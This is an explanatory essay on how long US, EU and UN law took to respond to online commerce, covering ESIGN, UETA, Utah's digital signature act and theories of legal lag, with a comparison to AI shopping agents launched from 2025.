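# How Long Law Took to Respond to Online Commerce, and What That Suggests for AI Agents

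## Online commerce, AI agents and the kinds of law involved

Online commerce is the sale of goods and services over computer networks. Its familiar form, ordering from a website and paying by card, dates from 1994. At that time, sellers could not be sure that a court would enforce a contract made by clicking a button, and few laws dealt specifically with the new ways a distant seller could cheat a buyer. Legislators in the United States settled most of the doubt about contracts within about six years, but many of the laws that protect people online took between ten and thirty years.

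An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task of several steps for a person, such as finding a flight, filling in the passenger's details and paying. Companies began selling these agents to ordinary customers around the start of 2025. The history of online shopping is an obvious precedent for estimating how soon law will deal with them, but it may not be a good one.

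### Online selling since 1994

The usual starting point for online commerce is 11 August 1994. At noon that day Phil Brandenberger of Philadelphia bought a Sting CD from Net Market, a start-up in Nashua, New Hampshire. He paid $12.48 plus shipping and sent his Visa number encrypted so that an eavesdropper could not read it. Peter Lewis (1994) described the purchase in *Attention Shoppers*, published in the next day's *New York Times*.

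Net Market had already sold CDs, flowers and books for several months, by less secure means, before the sale described in Vice's *The First Thing Sold Online Was a Sting CD*, an interview with one of its founders. Techdirt's *Error 402* points out this detail, which appears near the end of the newspaper article. In France, people shopped from home in the 1980s through Minitel, a network of terminals older than the web, according to the Computer History Museum. Net Market added a safe way to send a card number to a stranger, and the founder told Vice that security had looked like the hurdle to clear from the outset. A few months either way in 1994 hardly matter for measuring how long law took to respond, but starting from Minitel would add a decade.

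Amazon opened as an online bookshop in July 1995. eBay followed in September under the name AuctionWeb and let private individuals sell to one another.

The US government had no official count of online retail sales until 2 March 2000, when the Commerce Department released its first estimate, $5.3 billion for the last quarter of 1999. President Bill Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the First Estimate of E-Commerce Retail Sales*, called it a "historical landmark". The Census Bureau, which is part of the department, had surveyed more than 12,000 retail firms to produce it. More than five years after the Sting CD, online sales were still less than 1% of retail sales. E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Releases First National Online Sales Figures* reported a share of 0.64% of the quarter's $821.2 billion total.

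The share has since grown to more than a sixth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Data on Fast-Growing Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2020) put it at 16.1% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic had closed many shops. The bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) gives 17.1% for the second quarter of 2026 ($340.2 billion out of $1,986.5 billion). PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports nearly 18% for the third quarter.

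Congress legislated while online commerce was still small. In June 2000, when online shops had less than 1% of retail sales, it passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (ESIGN), which made electronic contracts valid across the country.

### Agents that buy

OpenAI released an agent called Operator on 23 January 2025, at first only to US customers on its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the program used its own browser to work on ordinary websites. It took screenshots and then clicked, scrolled and typed, so a shop did not have to change anything to receive its orders. OpenAI suggested buying groceries as one use. It had trained Operator to hand the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details, and meant it to ask for approval before submitting an order. In July 2025 OpenAI made Operator part of ChatGPT.

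January 2025, like August 1994, is a convenient but inexact date. In October 2024, Anthropic, a rival company, had released a test version of a model that could operate a computer. But members of the public could subscribe to Operator and have it shop for them.

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced on 29 September that US users could now buy from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for crafts and vintage goods, one item at a time and without leaving the conversation. The user tapped a button and confirmed the order, the address and the payment. ChatGPT then passed the details to the seller through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard format that OpenAI had written with the payments company Stripe. The seller could accept or decline the order. If it accepted, it took the payment, shipped the goods and handled returns as usual.

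Other companies brought out their own versions. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes similar features from the AI search company Perplexity, and an Amazon tool called "Buy For Me", which places orders with outside merchants for Amazon's customers. In June 2026, Perplexity's purchase button still worked only for US customers at shops connected to PayPal's checkout, according to the investment firm Activant Capital.

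By late 2026 an agent could make a purchase either through a protocol such as OpenAI's, which the shop had chosen to support, or by operating the shop's public web pages, as Operator did. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the merchants that the fraud-prevention company serves, shows that the share of agent orders placed through shops' own pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September 2026 to 80% in the week of 23 November. Between those weeks Meta launched Muse, an agent that operates web pages and accounted for 53% of agent orders by the end of November. The route matters for law because a shop that supports a protocol has agreed to deal with agents on known terms, while a shop whose order form an agent fills in may not know that it is dealing with a program. Retailers have taken different views of this, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*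 (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents from its site.

Much of the published evidence doesn't measure how much people use these agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that visits to US retail sites from AI chat services and AI browsers had risen 91% in a year, and that those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than others did. But Adobe counts people who click a link, and most of those who buy presumably place the order themselves. Forter counts only orders that an agent placed. During the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, these orders ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season on its network, which suggests there were very few in 2025.

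A growth multiple does not show what share of all orders agents place. The best available figure for that share is second-hand. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article by a Chinese business news site on American Black Friday spending, cites Forter data that put agents at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. These shares are hard to reconcile with the order sizes Forter reports, which average $218 for agents and $98 for people buying directly. At those prices, 0.4% of orders would make up about 0.9% of spending, not 0.2%. The shares and the order sizes may cover different periods or merchants. One can say with some confidence that agents account for less than 1% of online sales, and perhaps much less.

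If agents handle between 0.2% and 0.9% of online spending, and online spending is about 17% of retail, then agents handle between 0.03% and 0.15% of retail sales. The first Census figure for online shops, from late 1999, was 0.64%. The comparison is rough because Forter's merchants are spread around the world and some sell travel, which the Census Bureau does not class as retail. Still, agents appear to have a much smaller share of the market than online shops had when Congress acted.

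Shopping by AI agents is also much younger than online commerce was in 1999, at not quite two years old against more than five, and it is growing faster. Agent orders on Forter's network rose sixteenfold in the 90 days to 29 November 2026. Another quarter like that would bring agents close to the 1999 level on the low estimate and well past it on the high one. It would be rash to expect one, because those 90 days included both the launch of Muse and the start of the holiday season. Customers are wary, too. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them.

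### How law gets made

"The law" on any of this may come from several different bodies, and each of them works at its own speed.

In the United States, Congress makes federal statutes. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A federal statute applies across the country and prevails over conflicting state law. Each of the fifty states makes its own statutes in much the same way, through its legislature and governor. Contract law is mostly state law, so a web shop with customers in every state faced up to fifty sets of rules on whether an electronic order counted as a contract.

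Uniform acts exist to deal with that problem. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, drafts them and recommends them to every state legislature. A uniform act has no legal force in a state until that state enacts it, and the state may alter it first. The most relevant example here is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the commission finished in 1999. UETA has no single date on which it became law, because states enacted it at different times. At least 21 had done so within about a year of ESIGN, according to FindLaw's *Law Catches Up With E-Commerce*, and 49 have now, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

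Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency. In consumer matters, that is most often the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. An agency typically publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. It can use only the powers Congress has given it, and a company that objects to a rule can ask a court to strike it down.

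Courts also make law by deciding disputes. When an appeals court settles what a statute means or extends an older principle to new facts, its decision binds the lower courts under it. But this only happens if someone who has suffered or fears a loss is willing to sue and not settle. FindLaw observed soon after ESIGN that American courts had generally been slow to deal with the problems of online commerce.

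The European Union legislates mainly through regulations and directives. The European Commission proposes each law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must normally both agree to it. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law, in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each country must pass its own law to reach that result. The E-Commerce Directive of June 2000 gave governments until January 2002 to do this. A directive therefore has a single EU adoption date, but the national laws that carry it out have their own dates.

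The United Nations has no power to legislate on commerce. Its Commission on International Trade Law publishes model laws, such as the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. A country may copy, adapt or ignore them, as an American state may with a uniform act.

### Enabling law and protective law

The laws that followed the web were of two kinds. One kind, enabling law, makes a new way of doing business valid or removes a legal obstacle to it. ESIGN, for example, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because it is electronic. It doesn't require anyone to use electronic contracts. It removes a reason to doubt that they are enforceable, and most businesses stand to gain from that.

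Protective law forbids a harm, or gives the people harmed a right or a remedy. For example, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 addressed websites that offered a free trial and then charged the customer's card every month. Internet sellers may not do this unless they clearly disclose the terms, obtain the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Some businesses stand to lose money from a law like this, and may well lobby against it. Congress passed this act more than sixteen years after the Sting CD sale, and ESIGN less than six years after it.

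One statute can contain both kinds of law. Consumer advocates worried that buyers would overlook important notices if businesses could send them electronically, so ESIGN also requires a business to get a consumer's express agreement before replacing a legally required paper notice with an electronic one. ESIGN was still mainly an enabling law, with this protection as a condition.

AI agents may already have much of the enabling law they need, which web shops did not have at the start. In 1994 a seller had reason to want a new statute before relying on electronic contracts. UETA's drafters wrote rules for automated programs in 1999, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the act probably already allows an agent to make a binding purchase for its user. If that is right, much of the enabling law for agents arrived a quarter of a century before the agents did, and the wait will mostly be for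 protective law. Simply moving these intervals forward by three decades would put enabling law around 2031 and a good deal of protective law in the late 2030s or after. But the delays after 1994 were longest and most varied for protective law, from about ten years to thirty, and it is far from clear that they can usefully predict the years after January 2025.

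## What legal lag is and how it is measured

Legal lag is the time between a chosen start date and a chosen legal response. The start may be the first use of a technology, the first harm from it, or the point when its use became widespread. The response may be a statute, an agency rule or a court decision. For instance, the lag from the online sale of a Sting CD in 1994 to the ESIGN Act in 2000 is a little under six years.

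The choice of start and end dates for measuring legal lag is a matter of judgment, but both should concern the same problem in the same place. The sixteen years from Net Market's sale of a Sting CD in 1994 to the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act don't meet that standard, because Net Market charged its customer once, for a CD he wanted, while the act dealt with free trials that turned into monthly charges. The lag for the act should be counted from when sellers began doing that online, presumably some time after 1994.

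Enabling law and protective law therefore need different start dates. Doubt about whether electronic contracts are enforceable exists from the first such contract, so the lag for enabling law naturally starts at first use, while the lag for protective law starts at the first harm. Because the first harm is rarely recorded, the measurement has to start from the first complaint, lawsuit or news report, which makes the measured lag somewhat shorter than the real one.

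End dates can be ambiguous too. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation two years before the regulation began to apply. The adoption date is right for measuring how fast lawmakers work, and the later date for measuring how long people went without protection. Some lags have not ended yet, and an average that leaves them out will make law look faster than it is.

### Uncertainty, slow enforcement and choosing to wait

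People often confuse lag with legal uncertainty. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) calls law uncertain when lawyers are far from agreeing on the legal consequences of some known conduct, or when strong arguments support more than one answer. Law exists in these cases, but nobody can be sure how it applies. She recalls a story, which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes liked to mock, of a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns, even though ordinary law covered them.

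Some new devices are harder to fit under existing rules than churns. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses, 2003) describes an English case of 1955 about telex, a system for sending typed messages over a wire. Earlier cases indicated that an acceptance by telephone took effect when and where the other side received it, but a different rule applied to acceptance by post. Telex was instant, like a telephone call, and written, like a letter. The court applied the telephone rule, but a good lawyer could have argued for the postal rule.

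American web sellers in the late 1990s were in much the same position as those telex users. According to FindLaw, lawyers had to "cobble together arguments" that electronic contracts were as good as paper ones. Doubt about enforceability lasted six years, from the first encrypted web sale to ESIGN, though sellers' contracts were probably enforceable for most of that time.

Slow enforcement is a separate problem, in which the law is clear enough but nobody applies it in time. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled on how Microsoft had treated its competitors about six years earlier, and the judges worried that the software market had since changed. Faster courts might have helped, but replacing the main antitrust statute, which dates from 1890, would not have helped much.

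Legislators may also leave a matter alone on purpose. Bennett Moses notes that a parliament can always stay passive, because courts cannot refuse a case on the ground that the law is unclear. She finds courts slow and piecemeal but sometimes better than a legislature at settling unclear law, and wants legislators to consider leaving it to them. Years without legislation may therefore be deliberate, in which case it would be a mistake to count them as lag. But a decision to wait looks the same as a failure to act unless there is a record of it, such as an official report that recommended doing nothing.

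### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that laws, customs and institutions tend to change later than the material conditions they adjust to. He called the delay cultural lag and measured it as the number of years between the change in conditions and the adjustment.

Ogburn's main example was workplace injury. On farms and in small workshops accidents were rare, so it was tolerable that injured workers had to sue and prove their employer's fault. Machine industry made accidents common. Meanwhile American courts developed defences that protected employers, such as the rule that a worker could recover nothing if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. States eventually remedied this with workers' compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit. No state had such a law in force before 1910, and 42 of the 48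 had one by 1921.

Ogburn could therefore date the end of the lag fairly closely, to about 1915. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted accidents in the nineteenth century, so he estimated deaths from later figures. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. If one in a thousand died at work that year, roughly the rate for 1913, there were some 3,500 deaths, which he thought was enough to justify a compensation law. He put the start between 1850 and 1870 and the lag at about half a century.

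Ogburn used the same method to estimate around 300,000 deaths between 1870 and 1910. This is an early estimate of gap harm, the loss that people suffer between a harm's first appearance and an effective legal response. It is too high, since many of those men would have died even under a compensation law. Ogburn argued only that such laws push employers to prevent some accidents.

The weak point in Ogburn's measurement is its start date. A toll of 3,500 deaths calls for a new law only if one already thinks the state should do something about them, so Ogburn was dating the moment at which he thought the law should have changed. Osborne's *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* rejects the whole hypothesis, partly for ambiguity, selective bias and the difficulty of measuring its concepts. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the hypothesis lasted because it let social scientists take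 sides on public questions while appearing to measure something. Starting from a dated event, such as a first sale or a first complaint, avoids much of this problem. The resulting figure measures how long the law took, but not whether that was too long.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason why lags might be hard to shorten. While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects show only once people have deployed it widely and built economic life around it.

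This dilemma is worse for protective law than for enabling law. Congress could declare electronic contracts valid without knowing which frauds would follow, but it could hardly have banned a fraud that nobody had thought of. Some of the difference in speed between ESIGN and the protective laws may be the time that harms took to appear. As remedies, Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

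The worry that law lags behind technology is now called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In a fuller account from 2011, he describes legislators writing rules for current conditions and then failing to update them. He also thinks lawmaking has been slowing down, because Congress tends to wait for a crisis and agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend each rule in court.

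The Delaney Clause, a 1958 US food law, is an example of a failure to update a statute. It banned any food additive that caused cancer in animal tests, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Soon afterwards, evidence suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not revise the law until 1996. This lag in revising a statute needs to be measured separately from the lag in passing one.

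ESIGN also has a revision lag. Consumers who agree to receive legally required notices electronically must do so in a way that reasonably shows they can open them. Westlaw Today's *E-Sign Works* (2021) calls this requirement a product of its time, since in 2000 nobody expected consumers to make contracts on their phones. In January 2021 a federal task force recommended that Congress drop it.

It is less clear that law in general is falling further behind. Much of the evidence consists of examples, along with statements by experts in fields such as nanotechnology and genetics that regulation has not kept up. These experts probably notice the gaps more than the many cases in which old law worked. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield argues that law can keep up and is often far ahead of technology. UETA's 1999 rules on automated programs support his view.

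Bennett Moses objects to the idea that law and technology are in a race. That idea assumes each is at some measurable stage of progress, and she sees no good reason to think of either that way. Most new products need no new law. Murder laws apply whatever the weapon, and existing traffic rules apply to the latest cars.

When new technology does cause legal problems, she finds that they are of four kinds. People may want a special law to ban, limit or encourage the new activity. They may be unsure how existing law applies. An old rule may cover too much or too little, as a ban on vehicles in a park might catch a silent, harmless car of the future but miss a noisy one that flies overhead. Or a rule may no longer be justified, as when human flight undermined the old doctrine that a landowner owns the air up to the heavens.

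If she is right, nobody can say how many years law is behind the web, though one can say how long it took to settle whether an electronic message counts as a signed writing. Bennett Moses calls something very close to this the law's rate of "adaptation", meaning how fast lawmakers clarify or amend the law to deal with a particular problem that a technology has raised. Legal lag is much the same idea, measured using dates.

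### The law of the horse

In the 1990s, lawyers argued about whether online activity needed its own law. Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, said it did not in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk to internet lawyers. The title came from a former law dean at the University of Chicago who was proud that the school offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases concern horses, because people buy them, race them and get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would understand contracts and injuries badly. Easterbrook thought the same was true of a student who read only computer cases. He also thought lawyers were poor at predicting technology, noted that they had not yet settled how copyright applied to the photocopier, and said they could do "by and large, nothing" about computer networks.

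He didn't quite mean it, since he went on to ask for clearer rules, for property rights in things such as website addresses, and for standard formats in which programs could negotiate permission to copy a work. He wanted people to be able to make their own bargains. ESIGN fits that aim rather well, because it lets an electronic bargain count as a bargain and leaves the terms to the parties.

*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) replied to Easterbrook, arguing that law is only one of four things that constrain what people do. The others are social norms, markets and what Lessig called architecture, meaning the way the physical world happens to be or, online, the software. An old rule may depend on some feature of the physical world without anyone noticing, and work badly once that feature is gone.

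One of his examples was a shop where a guard writes down the customer's name and an employee follows her along the aisles, timing how long she looks at each item. She would notice and could decide whether to shop there. A website can do all of this without her knowledge, so she never gets to make that choice. Lawmakers may then change the rule or try to change the software so that the old rule works again.

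Their disagreement comes down to whether the old rules relied on facts that the web removed. The rules on the validity of contracts mostly did not, once somebody had settled what counted as a writing and a signature, and Easterbrook's advice has held up well there. It has held up less well for hidden tracking and for monthly charges that a seller buries in the terms of a free trial. Easterbrook thought the market would take care of contract terms, because sellers can charge more for terms that buyers like, just as they can for a larger disk drive. That works only if buyers know the terms, and much of the protective law that came late dealt with things that buyers could not easily see.

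Easterbrook's side still has defenders. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the common law, the body of general principles that judges have built up through cases, already contains the most powerful tools for governing new technology, including AI. It argues that special statutes protect established companies and replace sound older principles with brittle rules. If so, a long lag may be a good result. Judging a lag therefore requires knowing not only how long it lasted, but also how much harm people suffered in the meantime and how much of it a law would have prevented.

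### Electronic signatures as a grid

Electronic signatures show how much depends on the choice of dates. The table pairs three reasonable start dates with three reasonable end dates.

| Start date | First state statute (Utah, 1995) | Federal statute (ESIGN, 2000) | Near-complete state adoption of UETA (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperless ordering between firms, by 1990 | about 5 years | about 10 years | about 31 years |
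| First encrypted web sale, August 1994 | under 1 year | about 6 years | about 27 years |
| Online shops reach 1% of retail sales, about the end of 2000 | more than 5 years early | a few months early | about 20 years |

Two of the start dates are approximate. Firms were already sending each other orders by computer by 1990, so lags measured from that date are minimums. The online share of retail sales was rising but still below 1% when Congress passed ESIGN, so it reached 1% at about the end of 2000. If that date is off by a few months, ESIGN could have been about on time rather than a few months early, but little else would change.

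The end date of 2021 comes from Westlaw Today, which reported in October of that year that Illinois and Washington State had adopted versions of UETA within the previous two years. That left New York as the only state that had not adopted UETA, though it had its own statute making electronic signatures enforceable.

The law took less than a year, about six years, or 27 years to respond to the first encrypted web sale, depending on which response is counted. The first statute came within a year, but in only one state. It took 27 years for nearly all the state legislatures to adopt versions of one text, though web sellers did not have to wait that long, because ESIGN had covered sales across state lines since 2000. The six-year figure is the most useful for comparison with AI agents because it runs from the first use to a law that covered sales throughout the country.

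Legal lag can be measured in years or by how large an activity had become when the law arrived. By the second measure, ESIGN was early, as the last row of the table shows. State adoption of UETA, by contrast, was nearly complete only after the pandemic had pushed the online share to 16.1%.

Market share is also a rough measure of lag. Retail figures leave out trade between firms, where paperless ordering began, and the 1% threshold is arbitrary. But market share reflects how fast a market grows, which a count of years does not. If AI agents keep growing faster than online shops did, a law that takes six years to pass will apply to a much bigger market than ESIGN did, and more people will already have been exposed to whatever has gone wrong.

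### A law that came too soon

The shortest lag in the table is for a law that failed. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 gave legal force to signatures that used one particular technique, in which a licensed company vouched for the signer's identity. Hardly anyone used it, and Utah repealed the act in 2006. If any legal response counts as the end of the lag, Utah took less than a year to respond to electronic signatures, even though its law had almost no effect.

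The better rule is to measure the lag to an effective response, meaning one that changes the legal position of the people who had the problem. An ordinary web shopper placed an order by typing in a card number and clicking a button, and Utah's act did not make that order more secure in law. For purchases from sellers in other states, the doubt lasted until ESIGN, in Utah as elsewhere. The lag was therefore under a year to a first response and about six years to an effective one. Both figures are worth giving whenever they differ this much.

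Judging whether a law was effective requires evidence of what happened after it passed. For ESIGN and UETA, Westlaw Today reported no known case in more than 20 years of a court denying legal effect to a signature or contract solely because it was electronic. Courts might well have enforced most of these contracts without the statutes, but businesses rely on the two laws every day, while they largely ignored Utah's law.

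Ogburn acknowledged in 1922 that an adjustment might come before the change it was meant for, but he thought this would take a very high degree of planning and prediction. Utah's legislators wrongly predicted how people would sign things online. The mistake did little harm, because few people had come to depend on the act and the state could repeal it easily. It would have done far more harm if the act had made its technique compulsory, since web shops would then have had to use it or stop selling in Utah.

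## Laws that made electronic contracts valid

When Phil Brandenberger bought his Sting CD in 1994, many American laws were still based on the assumption that important contracts would be on paper. The best known is the Statute of Frauds, which England first enacted in 1677 to stop people from lying in court about contracts that were never made. Its modern American form is in the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial statutes that the states have adopted in nearly the same words. Under the Code, a court generally will not enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without some writing signed by the party resisting the sale. The rule did not apply to the CD or to most early online purchases, which cost less, but it did apply to an expensive computer or a factory's order for a truckload of parts.

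Thousands of narrower rules also required writings and signatures for other kinds of transaction. *The Legal Requirements for Creating Secure and Enforceable Electronic Transactions* (Smedinghoff, 2002) cites a count of more than 5,500 such sections in Georgia's statutes and more than 8,000 in Ohio's. Federal law had similar requirements.

The doubt about electronic messages had some basis in case law. In 1996 the Georgia Court of Appeals held that a fax was not a writing, though the state's supreme court reversed the decision the following year. Signatures were less of a problem. Towle explains in *E-Signatures* that the Code had for fifty years accepted any symbol as a signature if a party adopted it with the intention of authenticating a document. An X could be enough, and in 1996 a New Jersey court accepted an account number on the back of a check. The same year, New York's highest court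 refused to accept as a signature the sender's name that a fax machine prints along the top of a page, because the machine prints it whether or not anyone means to sign. Since intention was the test, a typed name or a click could easily be a signature. It was harder to say whether the thing signed was a "writing", because the Code defined a writing as something in tangible form.

### Contracts signed in advance

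Large firms ran into this problem well before the web. *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA* (Wittie and Winn, 2000) dates the large-scale use of electronic data interchange to about 1980. In electronic data interchange, one firm's computer sends orders directly to another's. Firms dealt with the legal doubt by signing a paper contract before the first electronic order. The main American template was the American Bar Association's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement*, published in June 1990.

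Under this agreement, two firms listed the kinds of document they would exchange, and each chose a code as its signature. They agreed that any listed document, properly sent, would count as a "writing", and that a document with the code attached would count as "signed". In case a court disagreed, they also promised not to challenge any resulting contract for lack of paper. A contract formed only when the seller's acceptance reached the buyer's computer, so if an order was open for ten days and the acceptance arrived on the eleventh, there was no contract.

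*Electronic data interchange* (1991), by the staff of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), compared twelve agreements and sets of guidelines of this sort, from countries as far apart as Britain and New Zealand. Several used the same two devices, the definition and the promise. The staff regarded them as only a first step, because a contract binds only the people who make it. A tax office, for example, could still demand paper records. The firms also had to know each other beforehand. A manufacturer could sign a paper agreement with each of its suppliers, but a shop could not do so with every stranger who might visit its website. The American Bar Association had in any case written its agreement for trade between businesses, not for consumers.

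These contracts may well have delayed legislation, since they met the needs of the firms that could best afford to lobby for it. Commerce can grow large without a statute. *Defining International Electronic Commerce* (Ritter, 1992) points out that American banks were moving more than a trillion dollars a day electronically before any uniform law governed the transfers. Ritter thought businesses sought new commercial law either when a practice had grown common enough to need shared rules or when they avoided a practice because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the law forbade it. By the mid-1990s, both conditions applied to web selling.

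### Utah picks a technology

Utah acted first, when its governor signed the Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995. Biddle calls the act "complex and ambitious" in *Misplaced Priorities*. It defined a digital signature as one particular technique, in which the signer has two keys, which are long numbers. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Her software computes a short digest of the message, which would change if anyone altered a single character, and encrypts the digest with her private key. The recipient decrypts it with her public key, computes a digest from the received message, and compares the two. If they match, the holder of the private key signed the message and nobody has altered it since.

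The comparison cannot show who holds the private key. Utah therefore licensed companies, called certification authorities, to check people's identities and issue certificates linking each person to a key. Buyers had to get a certificate before they could benefit from the act. Wittie and Winn add that few of the companies issuing certificates to the public checked applicants with any rigor, and that home computers were not secure enough to keep a private key safe. A certificate was therefore weaker proof of identity than the legislators had supposed.

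Certificates did become a routine part of online shopping, but not for signing contracts, which is how Utah's legislators had expected people to use them. Web browsers use them to identify a shop's server and set up an encrypted connection with it.

Utah backed away from its digital signature act in stages, starting with a rewrite of most of it in 1996. *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) ended the corporations division's duty to act as a certification authority, and in the same session the state adopted UETA, which favours no particular technology. Windley (2005), in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, thought repeal was "not a bad thing" because nobody was using the law, but wanted Utah to try again by issuing a digital signature with every driver's license. The governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006 (National Notary Association, *UT Senate Bill 20*), eleven years and a day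 after the original act.

Meanwhile, other states had passed their own laws. Minnesota, Mississippi, Missouri, New Mexico and Washington followed Utah. Alaska, Georgia, Kentucky and Nebraska named no technique but set conditions that digital signatures clearly met. Usually a signature had to be unique to the signer, under the signer's sole control, verifiable, and linked to the document so that any change to the document would invalidate the signature. Oklahoma, Tennessee and Virginia replaced "writing" with the broader term "record". Alabama allowed people to file tax returns electronically. Wittie and Winn report that by August 2000 only Massachusetts and Michigan had passed no such law.

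According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*, some people saw no harm in states having different digital signature laws, because they expected users to choose the most sensible scheme. Others feared fifty inconsistent laws. Shops that sold nationally had good reason to share that fear.

### Functional equivalence and the UN Model Law

In 1985, long before Utah legislated, the UN trade law commission (UNCITRAL) concluded that courts could cope fairly well with computer records as evidence, and that requirements for paper and signatures were the more serious problem. It recommended that governments review those requirements, but gave them no text to enact until 12 June 1996, when it adopted the Model Law on Electronic Commerce. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all countries.

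UNCITRAL describes the Model Law as the first legislative text to adopt three principles that later laws have mostly shared. Non-discrimination means that nobody may deny a document legal effect solely because it is electronic. Technology neutrality means that the law does not require or favour a particular technique, as Utah's law mistakenly did. Functional equivalence provides tests for when an electronic message can be treated as equivalent to paper.

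A drafter who uses functional equivalence begins with the purposes of a paper requirement. Smedinghoff lists eleven purposes for requiring an agreement to be in writing. These include providing evidence that the parties meant to be bound, warning them that they are committing themselves, giving each side a copy, and letting an auditor check the transaction later. An electronic message does not have to serve all eleven purposes to satisfy every rule, since paper doesn't either. For example, a contract written in pencil is still a writing, even though it can be erased.

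The Model Law therefore sets a separate test for each requirement. Where a law requires writing, a message qualifies if people can access it later and refer to it. Where a law requires a signature, the sender must use a method that identifies her, shows that she approves the contents, and is reliable enough for the purpose. Where a law requires an original, there must be reliable assurance that the information is unchanged.

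Because the Model Law is neutral about technology, it requires only that a method be "as reliable as is appropriate", and a court may decide afterwards whether it was good enough, whereas Utah's act told a signer exactly what to do. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* remarks that UNCITRAL's reliability tests "do not produce Yes or No answers". Businesses evidently preferred some vagueness to the certainty of Utah's act, which came with a licensing scheme.

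Although its wording was neutral, the Model Law still reflected the technology of its time. Its drafters were thinking of firms that exchanged structured orders over closed networks, and UNCITRAL (2026) notes that a 2005 convention had to update several provisions for the internet. UNCITRAL's staff are now merging all its electronic commerce texts into one. Countries have adopted those texts unevenly, but more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the 1996 Model Law, according to Slaw.

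### The drafting of UETA

In August 1996, two months after UNCITRAL finished the Model Law, the Uniform Law Commission approved a drafting committee for an American act. *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (Gabriel, 2000) is a member's account. The committee planned to base its act on the Model Law and adopted much of it. It decided to respect freedom of contract, stay neutral between technologies, avoid regulation and change the law as little as possible. The commission, then called the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, approved the act at its Denver meeting on 29 July 1999.

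Three years is quick for a uniform act. By 2001 the commission had spent about a decade trying to revise the sales article of the Uniform Commercial Code and was still drafting. UETA, which has twenty-one sections, took less time partly because its drafters left most of contract law unchanged. Gabriel says they found very few places where the existing rules on evidence, proof and contract formation were inadequate.

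UETA's central rule is that an electronic record satisfies any law requiring a writing, and an electronic signature satisfies any law requiring a signature. This let a legislature deal with most of its paper requirements without amending them individually. Ohio, with its 8,000 sections, had adopted UETA by the end of 2000. An electronic signature may be any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so clicking a button can be enough.

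UETA does not cover wills, and it applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from conduct, such as handing over a business card with an e-mail address. The act also has rules for errors, for when a message counts as received, and for contracts made by electronic agents, which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step.

### Why Congress stepped in

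California was the first state to adopt UETA. Its governor signed the act on 16 September 1999, seven weeks after the Denver meeting (Thelen Reid, *California Is First State In Nation To Adopt Electronic Contracting Law*, 1999). But consumer advocates had persuaded the legislature to exclude many state laws from the act, and to change other provisions in ways that made it harder for businesses to deal with consumers electronically.

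This alarmed the technology and financial companies that had been counting on uniformity. By June 2000 eighteen states had enacted UETA and eleven more were considering it, which was fast for a uniform act. But according to Wittie and Winn, the companies worried that nationwide adoption would take too long, that important commercial states such as New York were passing quite different laws, and that advocates in other states were pressing for amendments like California's. So they asked Congress for a federal law modelled on UETA.

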